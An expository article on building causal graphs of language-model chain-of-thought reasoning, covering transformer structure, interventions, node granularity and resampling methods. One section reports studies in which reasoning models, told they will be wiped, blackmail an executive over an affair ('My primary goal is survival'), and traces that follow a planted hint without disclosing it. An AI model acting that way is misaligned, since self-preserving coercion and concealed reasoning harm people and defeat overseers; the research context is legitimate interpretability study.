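# Building token-level causal graphs of chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

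## What a causal graph of a chain of thought is

A causal graph of a chain of thought shows how earlier parts of a language model's written reasoning influence later parts. The chain of thought is the text that many language models produce before they give a final answer, and a trace is one particular chain of thought together with its answer. The graph's nodes are parts of the trace or of the computation behind it. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the earlier node changes the later one.

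Reading a trace shows what the model wrote and in what order, but it leaves open which earlier lines the later ones depended on. Take a small problem: "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 5. How many are left?" A model answers with the trace "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7". Most readers would draw the first four of these arrows without much thought:

```
3, 4 (question)       →   "3 × 4 = 12"
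"3 × 4 = 12"          →   "12 − 5 = 7"
5 (question)          →   "12 − 5 = 7"
"12 − 5 = 7"          →   "Answer: 7"
```

3, 4, 5 (question)    ⇢   "Answer: 7"     (possible, skips the steps)
```

The dashed arrow represents the possibility that the model gets 7 directly from the question, without using the two written steps. The problem is easy enough for this, and nothing in the text rules it out. How the model produces text explains why such a direct path can exist, and why it cannot produce the answer alone on a hard enough problem.

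### The grid of positions and layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run, called a forward pass, adds one token to the trace.

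Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write out what happens inside a pass. The token at position i first becomes a vector, h(i, 0), which combines an embedding of the token with an encoding of its position. The vector then goes through L layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

```
h(i, l + ½)  =  h(i, l)      +  attention( h(1, l), …, h(i, l) )
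h(i, l + 1)  =  h(i, l + ½)  +  feedforward( h(i, l + ½) )
```

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. At position i, it takes a weighted average of vectors derived from positions 1 to i, with weights that depend on the vectors. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at the final position into the next-token distribution. The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state of position i after layer l.

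Now put the hidden states in a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Here is the moment in the pens trace when the model has written "3 × 4 =" and is about to write "12" (counting each number as one token):

```
                        ┌──► draw one token ──┐
layer L     ●   ●   ●   ●                     │
  ...       ●   ●   ●   ●                     │
layer 1     ●   ●   ●   ●                     │
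tokens      3   ×   4   =   12 ◄──────────────┘
```

Real grids are large. The widely used open models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) have between 28 and 94 layers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with a 48-layer model whose traces averaged 4,208 tokens. An average trace therefore has about 202,000 hidden states, not counting the question. Each hidden state has arrows from its own position and all earlier ones in the layer below, for a total of about 425 million arrows.

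As long as the text stays fixed, each of these arrows goes up one layer and either stays at the same position or goes right. None goes left, because a later token cannot alter an earlier hidden state.

### The sampled token as bottleneck

Information can move from higher layers to lower ones only through the loop on the right of the drawing. The model's top layer produces a distribution over tokens, the software samples a token from it, and that token enters the bottom of the next column. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the drawing to argue that long serial reasoning has to appear in the text.

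Suppose a computation takes k steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and each layer performs one step. In a model with L layers, a path through the grid moves up one layer per step and reaches the top after L steps. It can then continue only by going back down through a sampled token. A path of k steps therefore passes through at least k/L − 1 sampled tokens, rounded up, which is three for 100 steps in a 28-layer model. Conversely, Li and colleagues show that writing T tokens raises the number of possible serial steps from a constant fixed by the depth to T.

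Counting one step per layer is a convention, and a slightly misleading one, since a layer does a lot of arithmetic. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. It treats the whole trace as one big circuit made of repeated copies of the model, with the outputs of earlier copies wired to the inputs of later ones, and bounds the longest chain of operations between one visible token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum text length, the bound ranges from 4,490 operations for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model. Quite a lot of computation can therefore fit between two tokens, but these are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that a model uses anything like that depth for reasoning.

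The formal impossibility proofs also need care, because they may apply only to very long inputs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that, for a 28-layer Qwen model, one well-known theorem starts to apply at an input length of about 10 to the power 10^34 tokens, whereas benchmark inputs have a hundred to a thousand. The counting argument does not rest on that theorem, and it has experimental support. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements of a finite group, a task that a running product solves one element at a time. With the chain of thought, the models solved every length tested; when the researchers erased it, accuracy fell to chance. Erasing it also lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500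 and AIME. The content of the chain therefore matters a great deal on such tasks, but erasing all of it does not show which tokens mattered.

The path from the top of one column down to the next also carries little information. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂(151,669), or about 17 bits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong et al., 2026) gives the general bound that N written tokens carry at most N × log₂(vocabulary size) bits. It adds that real text carries much less, because grammar and meaning make many tokens predictable. For comparison, *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates that a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, with 16 bits each, can hold about 41,000 bits. The next column receives only "12" from the top hidden state above "=", whatever else that state contains.

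Earlier positions can influence later ones through their hidden states in lower layers, as well as through the tokens. At the word "Answer", for example, layer 20 can attend to layer 19 of any earlier position, including those in the question, and pick up a partial result that no token spells out. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) calls the tokens the sole carrier of information between passes. The two claims are compatible because models keep a cache of earlier computations, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens. The paper compares the situation to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to a whiteboard in each interval. Such a person can do several sums in their head and write down only the last result.

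In the pens problem, one multiplication and one subtraction fit easily into a single pass, so the model doesn't have to use the written "12" to compute the answer. The architecture therefore allows the dashed arrow, but experiments are needed to tell whether it exists in a given model.

### Interventions, total effects and direct effects

The experiments need a definition of "influence", and the field takes it from the theory of causality associated with Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has four parts, which *CodeSCM* (2025) lists as follows:

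- outside variables U, whose causes lie beyond the model
- inside variables V
- a set of functions F, which compute the inside variables from the others
- a probability distribution over U

The graph follows from the functions. If the function for Y takes X as an input, there is an arrow from X to Y.

A language model fits this framework well. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the prompt tokens and the random numbers used in sampling as outside variables, and the tokens the model writes as inside variables. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a formulation by Chatzi and colleagues in which the model gives every vocabulary token a score, adds a random number to each score, and outputs the token with the highest sum. Once the random numbers are fixed, each token is a deterministic function of the preceding text. A researcher can then ask what the model would have written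 if one earlier token were changed and the random numbers stayed the same.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces one of the functions, usually with a constant. Setting X to a value is different from observing that X has that value. Over many problems like the pens one, the number in the first step and the number in the answer will correlate even in a model whose answer doesn't depend on its steps, because both numbers depend on the question. Overwriting the first step removes its dependence on the question.

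The total effect of X on Y is the difference that an intervention on X makes to Y when everything downstream of X may respond:

```
total effect  =  E[ Y | do(X = x′) ]  −  E[ Y | do(X = x″) ]
```

The direct effect of X on Y is how much Y changes when the researcher changes X but holds every other node at its original value, so that X can affect Y only through the arrow from X to Y.

Imagine two models that both write the trace above. Model A takes its answer from the second step. Model B works the answer out from the question and ignores the steps. An experimenter overwrites the first "12" with "13" and lets each model continue. Model A writes "13 − 5 = 8. Answer: 8". Model B writes "13 − 5 = 8. Answer: 7". The first step has a total effect of 1 on the answer in model A, and of 0 in model B. In model A that effect is entirely indirect: if the experimenter also pins the second step to its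 old text, the answer stays at 7. Undisturbed, the two models produce identical text, so no amount of careful reading would separate them. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) frames the same question for real models, asking whether the answer runs through the hidden states at the chain-of-thought positions. (Real models are messier than A and B. Some will notice that 3 × 4 is not 13 and correct it, and the measured effect then includes the correction.)

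Whether an effect is direct depends on which nodes the graph includes. Suppose the experimenter changes the first step to 13 and keeps the text "12 − 5 = 7" in place. The hidden states at that second step still change because they attend to the 13, and the answer attends to them. This influence of the first step on the answer is direct if the nodes are only pieces of text, but indirect if hidden states are nodes too. Two studies that choose different nodes can therefore report different direct effects for the same trace and both be right.

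The choice of intervention matters for the same reason. Bogdan and colleagues estimate total effects between sentences by resampling, in which the model regenerates the trace from some point onward, and direct effects by blocking attention to a sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines a structural causal model for the units of a single trace, in which each unit depends on the question, the units before it and noise. The paper distinguishes effects within that trace from effects on the distribution of traces the model might have written, and from effects among internal representations. Researchers call all of these causal structure, but a graph of one kind does not substitute for a graph of another.

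### The full graph and the sparse graph

Two different graphs are easy to confuse here. The first, the full computational graph, is the grid with the sampling loop added. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute it exactly, including the value at each node. It is nearly useless as an explanation, because almost everything connects to everything before it. If each number, word and symbol counts as one token, the pens trace has 15 tokens and therefore 105 possible arrows from an earlier token to a later one. A trace of 4,208 tokens has about 8.9 million.

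Researchers want a much smaller graph that contains only the effects large enough to matter, and the architecture does not supply it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) points out that since a token can depend on any token to its left, the structure a model actually follows could be any subgraph of the fully connected graph, and finding out which one takes experiments that change one variable at a time. The resulting graph usually has weighted arrows. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the graph at the finest grain, with one node per position and layer and a weight on each arrow for the strength of the contribution. Researchers then have to choose a threshold below which to remove arrows. The graph is not guaranteed to be sparse, because influence may also be spread over hundreds of arrows that each look negligible.

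Theory puts one constraint on the graph's shape. He et al. prove that if a chain of thought raises accuracy above what any fixed-depth computation could reach, its tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. On such tasks the true graph contains long paths, so a method that finds only short ones has missed part of the graph. The pens problem is not such a task, and its graph could be as simple as a single arrow from question to answer.

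### Where the idea comes from

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics older than language models, splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Researchers first applied it to language models around 2020, and in 2022 others used causal tracing to study how models recall facts. The main tool is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues for this technique. Circuit analysis developed alongside this work and looks for the few components that produce a given behaviour within a single forward pass.

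The restriction to one forward pass is a problem for chains of thought because a graph of one pass explains only one next-token distribution. The graphs of Guo and colleagues, for instance, each concern one chosen output, whereas the average trace in *Thought Anchors* took more than four thousand passes. In that paper, Bogdan and colleagues consider the single-pass framework too fine-grained for models that take their own output as input, so they analyze sentences instead, with an average of 144 per trace.

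A whole trace is harder to graph than a single forward pass, partly because it is larger and partly because each pass is connected to the next by a randomly sampled token. A small change to a hidden state might lower the probability of "12" from 0.99 to 0.97, and most runs would still produce the same text. Occasionally, though, the model would sample a different token and write a different continuation, perhaps twice as long, so later positions in the two traces would no longer correspond. Any method for graphing a whole trace must therefore either keep the original text fixed and measure how its probabilities change, or let the model keep writing and compare how the continuations end.

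## Choosing the nodes

Before measuring influence, a researcher has to decide which parts of the trace, or of the computation behind it, count as nodes. The coarsest option is to treat the whole chain of thought as one node. One experiment in *Correlation or Causation* does this by replacing the chain with a randomized one and measuring the change in the answer. This kind of test can show that the chain affects the answer, but not which lines are responsible.

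Finer nodes locate the influence more precisely but make the graph much larger. The table gives the sizes for a trace of 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, the averages in *Thought Anchors*, from a model with 48 layers and 40 attention heads per layer. Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention operation, each with its own weights. All the counts are calculated from these figures.

| Type of node | Nodes | Possible links |
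|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 144 | about 10,000 |
| 16-token chunk | 263 | about 34,000 |
| Token | 4,208 | 8.9 million |
| Token position and layer | 202,000 | 425 million |
| Attention head at a position | 8.1 million | 17 billion |

The first three rows count pairs of an earlier and a later node. The second-to-last row counts attention links once per layer, and the last row counts them once per head. Both include links from a position to itself. Features, the interpretable directions inside a model, have no row because their number depends on the extraction method.

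### Sentences, chunks and units set by the user

Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as a compromise between tokens and paragraphs. A sentence is more coherent than a token and often coincides with a reasoning step, while a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. They also have some evidence that sentences correspond to something inside the model. They sorted the sentences into eight functions, such as planning, recalling a fact or computing, and trained a simple classifier to predict each sentence's function from the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the sentence. Its macro-F1 score was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. However, another language model assigned the labels, and the classifier's success doesn't show that the reasoning model uses this information.

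A sentence graph can show which plan led to a calculation, but not which word of the plan influenced it. The average sentence has about 29 tokens, so one arrow between two sentences stands for roughly 850 pairs of tokens. Splitting mathematical text into sentences also takes some care. One of the sentences in *Thought Anchors* begins "1. Count the number of 4's", and a program that split at every full stop would make "1." a separate node.

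Sentences also vary in length, and removing a long one takes away more text, so a large effect may reflect length rather than importance. For this reason, Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, divides the trace into chunks of exactly 16 tokens. These chunks are also easy to reproduce and keep the number of nodes manageable, but their boundaries ignore grammar. In one trace, a chunk ends with "to see if there's a" and the next begins with "pattern. Let's start with". DRTC gives each chunk a signed score for whether it steers the model towards or away from the course the trace took. The first of these chunks scored +1.22 and the second −1.08. The negative score may belong to the new sentence that starts in the second chunk, or the cut itself may have produced the contrast; we can't tell which from the scores. Chang accepts that fixed chunks may miss the right granularity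 and suggests variable-size chunks as an extension.

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, lets the user divide the text into units in any way. In their experiments, they split the reasoning at blank lines, which reasoning models tend to produce anyway. They then merged neighbouring pieces until at most 100 remained, so a trace with 140 pieces became 60 single pieces and 40 pairs. They set this limit because their evaluation takes a lot of compute, so in long traces the available compute partly determined the nodes. They average the measured effect over the tokens of the later unit. This corrects for the length of the affected unit, but removing a longer unit still removes more text.

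Steps are the usual choice of node. Of the 13 methods that Wei and colleagues list in an overview, eight work on steps alone and one on tokens alone. But methods define "step" differently. Splitting the pens trace, "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7", into sentences gives three nodes. AttriCoT splits at blank lines by default, and DRTC uses 16-token chunks. The trace has no blank lines and only 15 tokens, so either split would turn it into a single node and leave no graph.

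### Single tokens

A token graph can show which number a later step copied, or whether a "not" changed the conclusion. An experimenter can also change "12" to "13" and leave the rest of the text alone. Deleting text is less clean. Wei and colleagues found that newline characters at the cut often merged with their neighbours into different tokens, so positions in the two versions no longer matched.

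Many tokens, such as the "=" in the pens trace or a single digit of a long number, mean little by themselves. If a tokenizer splits 419,430 into six digits, changing one of them may alter the value by 1 or by 100,000, depending on its position. A less obvious problem is that the hidden state at a token can hold much more than the token.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas and full stops can carry a summary of the phrase before them. The researchers replaced hidden states either at the punctuation or at the phrase itself and compared the effects. With no irrelevant text after the phrase, replacing the states at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens after the phrase, it had 1.15 times the effect. These were sentiment tasks, and long reasoning traces may behave differently.

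*SepLLM* (2024) builds on the same idea by training models in which a token can attend only to its close neighbours, the first tokens of the text, and the separators. This forces each separator to condense the segment before it. The paper argues that separators also take on this role in ordinary models because they are so frequent. That is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than a direct test.

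Suppose that in the pens trace the full stop after "3 × 4 = 12" stores the value 12. Stopping the second step from attending to the token "12" may change nothing, because the second step can get the value from the full stop. Blocking attention to the full stop instead would disrupt the calculation, and the graph would show an arrow from a punctuation mark to "12 − 5 = 7". Yet replacing the full stop with a semicolon might have no effect, since the semicolon could store the same value. A sentence node avoids this problem by keeping the number and its full stop together, whereas a fixed chunk separates them if its boundary falls between them.

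### States, heads and features

The graph needs nodes inside the model to distinguish the written token from the information stored at its position. Guo and colleagues use nodes that each represent a position and a layer. Such a graph can show, for example, that the value 12 reached the full stop by layer 10 and the second step by layer 20. But a hidden state mixes many kinds of information, and an arrow from one state to another doesn't show which kind mattered.

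Using attention heads as nodes splits the information flow more finely and can show which component moved the information. But heads can perform a function jointly, which makes single heads hard to interpret. Bogdan and colleagues identified heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences and then disabled groups of them. Disabling 128 of the 1,920 heads did not significantly change accuracy on mathematics problems. Disabling 512 lowered it from 64% to 28%, while disabling a control group of the same size lowered it to 37%. A single head at a single position will therefore often look unimportant, even if its group matters a great deal. A graph built from only some of the heads can also be misleading. When Chang blocked attention in only a subset of heads, the correlation with the original ranking of chunks ranged from 1.00 down to 0.22.

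Using features as nodes can give each node a meaning, so that an arrow might run from "multiplication" to "running total". In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned graphs of this type for GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on three sets of reasoning questions. The graphs contained only 5–6% of the possible arrows. Some of this sparsity may come from the learning procedure, because methods of this family usually penalize extra arrows. The graphs describe how concepts relate across a domain of questions, so they don't show where in a particular trace one concept influenced another.

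The nodes used for measurement can differ from those shown in the graph. Guo and colleagues compute contributions between features and then sum them by token position, which makes the graph far easier to read. Summing carries risks that apply equally to merging tokens into sentences.

### What merging can hide or invent

*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives a condition for merging variables: they must "work the same way" under the interventions that the researcher allows. The numbers in the pens question fail this condition. Treat "3 boxes of 4 pens" as one node and edit it in three ways, assuming that the model calculates correctly:

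```
3 boxes of 4 pens   →   Answer: 7     (original)
4 boxes of 4 pens   →   Answer: 11    (+4)
3 boxes of 3 pens   →   Answer: 4     (−3)
4 boxes of 3 pens   →   Answer: 7     (no change)
```

Both numbers affect the answer, but changing them together happens to leave it the same. An experimenter who tried only the last edit would conclude that the phrase had no effect. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) discusses the general problem with totals. Many settings of the parts give the same total, so the effect of the total is "ambiguous", a term the paper takes from Spirtes and Scheines (2004). In an example from *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), setting a merged variable to 1 produces the outcome with probability 0.8 or 0, depending on a detail that the merged variable leaves out.

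Opposite effects also occur in real traces. In one trace from *Thought Anchors*, about the digits in a book's page numbers, a sentence adding up the 4's lowered the probability of a later double-check by 0.22, while a sentence stating the final difference raised it by 0.23. If the two effects were additive, a node containing both sentences would seem to have almost no influence on the double-check. Likewise, the scores of Chang's two "pattern" chunks add up to only +0.13.

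Merging can also create a path that doesn't exist. The previous section compared model A, which uses its written steps, with model B, which ignores them when it answers. Now imagine a model C that copies "12" from the first step into the second but works out the 7 from the question. Its answer then copies the 7 from the second step:

```
By token:
  "12" in step 1      →   "12" in step 2
  question            →   "7" in step 2   →   "Answer: 7"

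By sentence (leaving out the question):
  step 1   →   step 2   →   answer
```

Each arrow in the sentence graph is correct, but together they wrongly imply that the first step influences the answer through the second. If an experimenter overwrites the first "12" with "13", model C writes "13 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7". The first step changes the "13" in the second sentence, but the answer depends on the "7". Any method that multiplies or adds arrow strengths along paths will make this mistake in a sentence graph, unless it also tests the path as a whole.

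Merging is sometimes safe. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that averaging detailed variables can, under suitable conditions, produce an exact coarser causal model. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies a related question for sums. If A affects C only through B, holding B fixed should remove the link between A and C. This remains true after summing in linear systems, but it generally fails in nonlinear ones, where a direct link from A to C can then appear even though none exists. Language models are nonlinear, so the linear result gives little assurance that merging is safe for them.

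How much this matters depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Keeping every token of the middle sentence loses no detail of the text. Detail is lost when the experimenter instead uses a summary of the sentence, such as an average of its hidden states, or a rule that treats similar sentences as equal. In their resampling experiments, Bogdan and colleagues treat two sentences as matching if their embeddings (vectors meant to represent meaning) have a similarity above 0.8. That rule could well match "3 × 4 = 12" with "3 × 4 = 13", even though the experiment needs to detect the difference between them.

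Merging pieces from different parts of a trace can also make the direction of an arrow ambiguous. If one node contains all the calculations and another contains all the checks, an early calculation may prompt a check and a later check may prompt a new calculation, so the arrow between the nodes could point either way. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) analyzes a four-variable example with this structure and concludes that the direction depends on which actions are available. Sentences and chunks avoid the problem because each covers one continuous stretch, and text can influence only what comes after it. Concept graphs can have the problem if a concept can recur.

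### From question to node type

A reasonable way to work is to begin with sentences and split a node wherever the conclusion depends on what happens inside it. For model C, splitting the second step into its "12" and its "7" would be enough to expose the false path. The starting point depends on the question:

| Question | Node type |
|---|---|
| Does the written reasoning affect the answer at all? | The whole chain |
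| Which plan, calculation or correction led to a later one? | Sentences |
| Which stretches matter most, at equal length? | Fixed chunks |
| Which number or word did a later step use? | Tokens |
| Where does the model keep a value after writing it? | Token position and layer |
| Which component moved the value? | Attention heads at a position |
| Which concept did the model pass on? | Features |

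## Finding edges by regenerating the text

When the nodes are sentences, the most direct way to look for an edge is to remove a sentence, have the model continue from that point, and see whether the answer changes. A single continuation is weak evidence, because random sampling might have changed the answer anyway. Bogdan and colleagues therefore generate many continuations and compare how often each answer appears.

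### Resampling at every sentence

For a sentence S in a trace, their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including S, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just before S, and let the model finish it 100 times. Each rollout now opens with a newly written sentence T in the place of S.
3. Drop the rollouts from step 2 in which T is too close to S in meaning, which here means an embedding similarity of 0.8 or more.
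4. Compare the answers in the remaining rollouts with the answers from step 1.

The rollouts that begin right after S also begin right before the next sentence, so each batch of 100 serves two neighbouring sentences. The score for the influence of S on the answer is a KL divergence:

```
importance(S)  =  KL( answers without S  ‖  answers with S )

KL( P ‖ Q )    =  sum over answers a of  P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )
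```

Suppose a model chooses between two answers. With the sentence in place, the rollouts split 80/20 between them; without it, they split 30/70. The score is then

```
0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8)  +  0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2)  =  −0.294 + 0.877  =  0.58 nats
```

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0. The score doesn't show which answer the sentence favoured. It also isn't symmetric, so swapping the two distributions changes it to 0.53.

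These numbers are noisy. A share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts, and of 11 points if only 20 replacements survive the filter. In the example, the 30% would have a standard error of 10 points with 20 survivors, and a measured share of 20% or 40% would have changed the score to 0.83 or 0.38. The filter often leaves few survivors, because its threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity in the dataset and so removes about half of all replacements. It removes more where the context determines what comes next, as in calculations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten survivors. Since KL divergence can't be negative, noise also tends to make an irrelevant sentence look slightly important.

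The filter is a problem for calculations in particular. If the embeddings of "3 × 4 = 13" and "3 × 4 = 12" are too similar to distinguish, the filter discards the rollouts that could show whether the answer depends on the number.

For an arrow between two sentences, the same rollouts serve again, but the outcome is now whether something like the later sentence turns up:

```
importance(S → F)  =  P( a sentence like F appears, with S )
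                    − P( a sentence like F appears, without S )
```

This score can be positive or negative. In the trace about page numbers, the plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A late decision to recheck the hundreds place raised the probability of the trace's final answer, which was wrong, by 0.41.

### Why planning scores high and calculation low

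Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in total. They left out everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on the answer.

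Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack had the highest average importance for the answer. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same questions. However, ten questions is a small sample, and the scores depend on which questions are chosen. On a problem that the model always solves, every sentence would score about zero, even those the answer depends on.

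An older way to measure importance is to interrupt the trace after each sentence, append "Therefore, the final answer is", and record how the forced answers change from one sentence to the next. When Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times per sentence on the same traces, the ranking changed, and calculations ranked highest.

In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It counts five digits, multiplies by four and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). As the model settles on 20, the share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily. The share jumps at sentence 13, where the model writes, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666 in decimal".

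Sentence 13 contains no result, so a model forced to answer right after it still has only the 20 to base its answer on. Forced answering therefore misses the change of direction there. The forced answer can shift at sentence 41, once the trace has worked out "18+1=19 bits". By then the model is well into the conversion, and if an experimenter removes that line, the model will probably redo the sum. Resampling lets the model continue from a given sentence, so it measures which answers the model goes on to reach instead of what it can conclude from the text so far.

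A calculation can have a low resampling score and still be necessary for the answer. The score compares a sentence with what the model would have written instead, not with leaving the sentence out. If every alternative leads to the same sum a line later, the sum scores near zero even though the answer depends on it. The same is true of a plan if the model's other plans work equally well.

### Content that comes back

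The filter in step 3 checks only the sentence that directly replaces S, so the model can still write the content of S two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) remove the content each time it returns. After resampling, they find the new sentence closest to S. If it is similar enough, they resample from there, and they repeat this until nothing similar appears. The number of rounds the content survives is its resilience. They then recompute importance using only rollouts in which nothing like S appears at any later point.

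The researchers tried this on a blackmail scenario in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. All types of sentence looked about equally important under the original score, but planning sentences stood out under the stricter one. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003.

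Macar and colleagues suggest that such statements are rationalizations after the fact and don't drive the blackmail. They call this a null finding and not definitive. Caution is warranted because removing the sentence doesn't remove the motive, since the emails in the prompt still announce the shutdown. The result is about the effect of the written sentence, which is what a graph of the text should show, but it is weak evidence about why the model resorts to blackmail.

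The high score for planning is also inflated, because part of the effect comes from how the method selects rollouts. A sentence like "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair" nearly states the outcome, so a rollout that never contains anything like it is almost by definition a rollout without blackmail.

The same paper gives an example of influence spread across many sentences. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace under the same question *without* the hint, then the first two, and so on, and ran 100 rollouts from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the trace,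 without a jump at any one sentence. A graph that keeps only strong arrows would lose most of that influence.

Pooling many traces can help when single sentences have weak effects. For a résumé-screening task, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces per résumé and candidate name, ran a single rollout from each sentence, and averaged over clusters of similar sentences. On one résumé, the remark that the candidate is bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a no in 99% of cases, so a ranking based only on which sentences occur with which answers would have put it first. But it had hardly any effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

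### Hand-written edits

An experimenter can write the replacement by hand, as in the earlier example of overwriting "12" with "13", or have the model generate it. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that express doubt, raise an ethical concern, or suggest a pause into traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For the rest, they let the model continue from the exact point of insertion and picked a continuation with the intended meaning.

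The sentences from elsewhere barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100%. The text around the insertion showed a smaller difference in the same direction. In the blackmail traces, the model ignored 24.5% of the hand-written sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. A hand-written edit may therefore have no effect because the model ignored an odd sentence, even if sentences of that kind do influence it.

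On MATH problems, the local result reversed, and the model ignored 9.2% of the hand-written sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The hand-written and resampled sentences in the blackmail test may also have differed in more than their origin. One hand-written example reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one reads "However, that's speculative", which refers to the idea just before it.

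Resampling, unlike editing by hand, can only test text that the model itself generates. A competent model will almost never write "3 × 4 = 13", so no reasonable number of rollouts will show what would follow from it. When a token is nearly certain, like the 12 in "3 × 4 = 12", the experimenter has to edit it by hand and accept that the model may detect the change.

### Forking tokens

Resampling also works at single tokens. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They first let the model write a base answer. At every position they then forced each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and ran 30 rollouts from each. The answer distribution at a position is the average over these tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

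```
answers at position t  =  sum over tokens w of  P(w | earlier text) × answers after w
```

This version needs no similarity filter, because two tokens are either the same or not. It uses about a million tokens per answer, so the researchers tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of the answers on a letter-joining task, 43% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 27% on the school mathematics set GSM8K. It found none on a simple coin-flip task.

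Some of these forks occur where a reader would expect them. In a question involving an American actress born on 19 June 1972, the model favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the token where it had to name her. It wrote "Mia", and nearly every rollout after that ended with Mia Sara. Other forks are more surprising. In a problem about electricity use, the leading answer was $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model followed "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis or with "by".

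An arrow from a parenthesis to the answer is correct, but the parenthesis probably affects the answer indirectly, by changing the words that follow, which then change the sum. The arrow doesn't show that the model uses the parenthesis when it computes the answer. Bigelow and colleagues studied one model, which was not trained the way today's reasoning models are, so their percentages may not apply to long traces with a lot of checking and backtracking.

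### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

All of these methods compare groups of rollouts, because any two rollouts differ by chance as well as by the edit. The Gumbel-max sampler from the first section, which picks the token with the highest sum of score and random number, makes it possible to hold the randomness constant instead. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator while the model writes, then edit a token and regenerate the text after it with the same random numbers.

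In this example, one step has two possible tokens, A and B, with random numbers 0.20 and 0.30. A token's score is the logarithm of its probability.

```
                    A                        B                     output
original  60/40     −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31     −0.92 + 0.30 = −0.62     A
edit 1    70/30     −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16     −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90     A
edit 2    40/60     −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72     −0.51 + 0.30 = −0.21     B
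```

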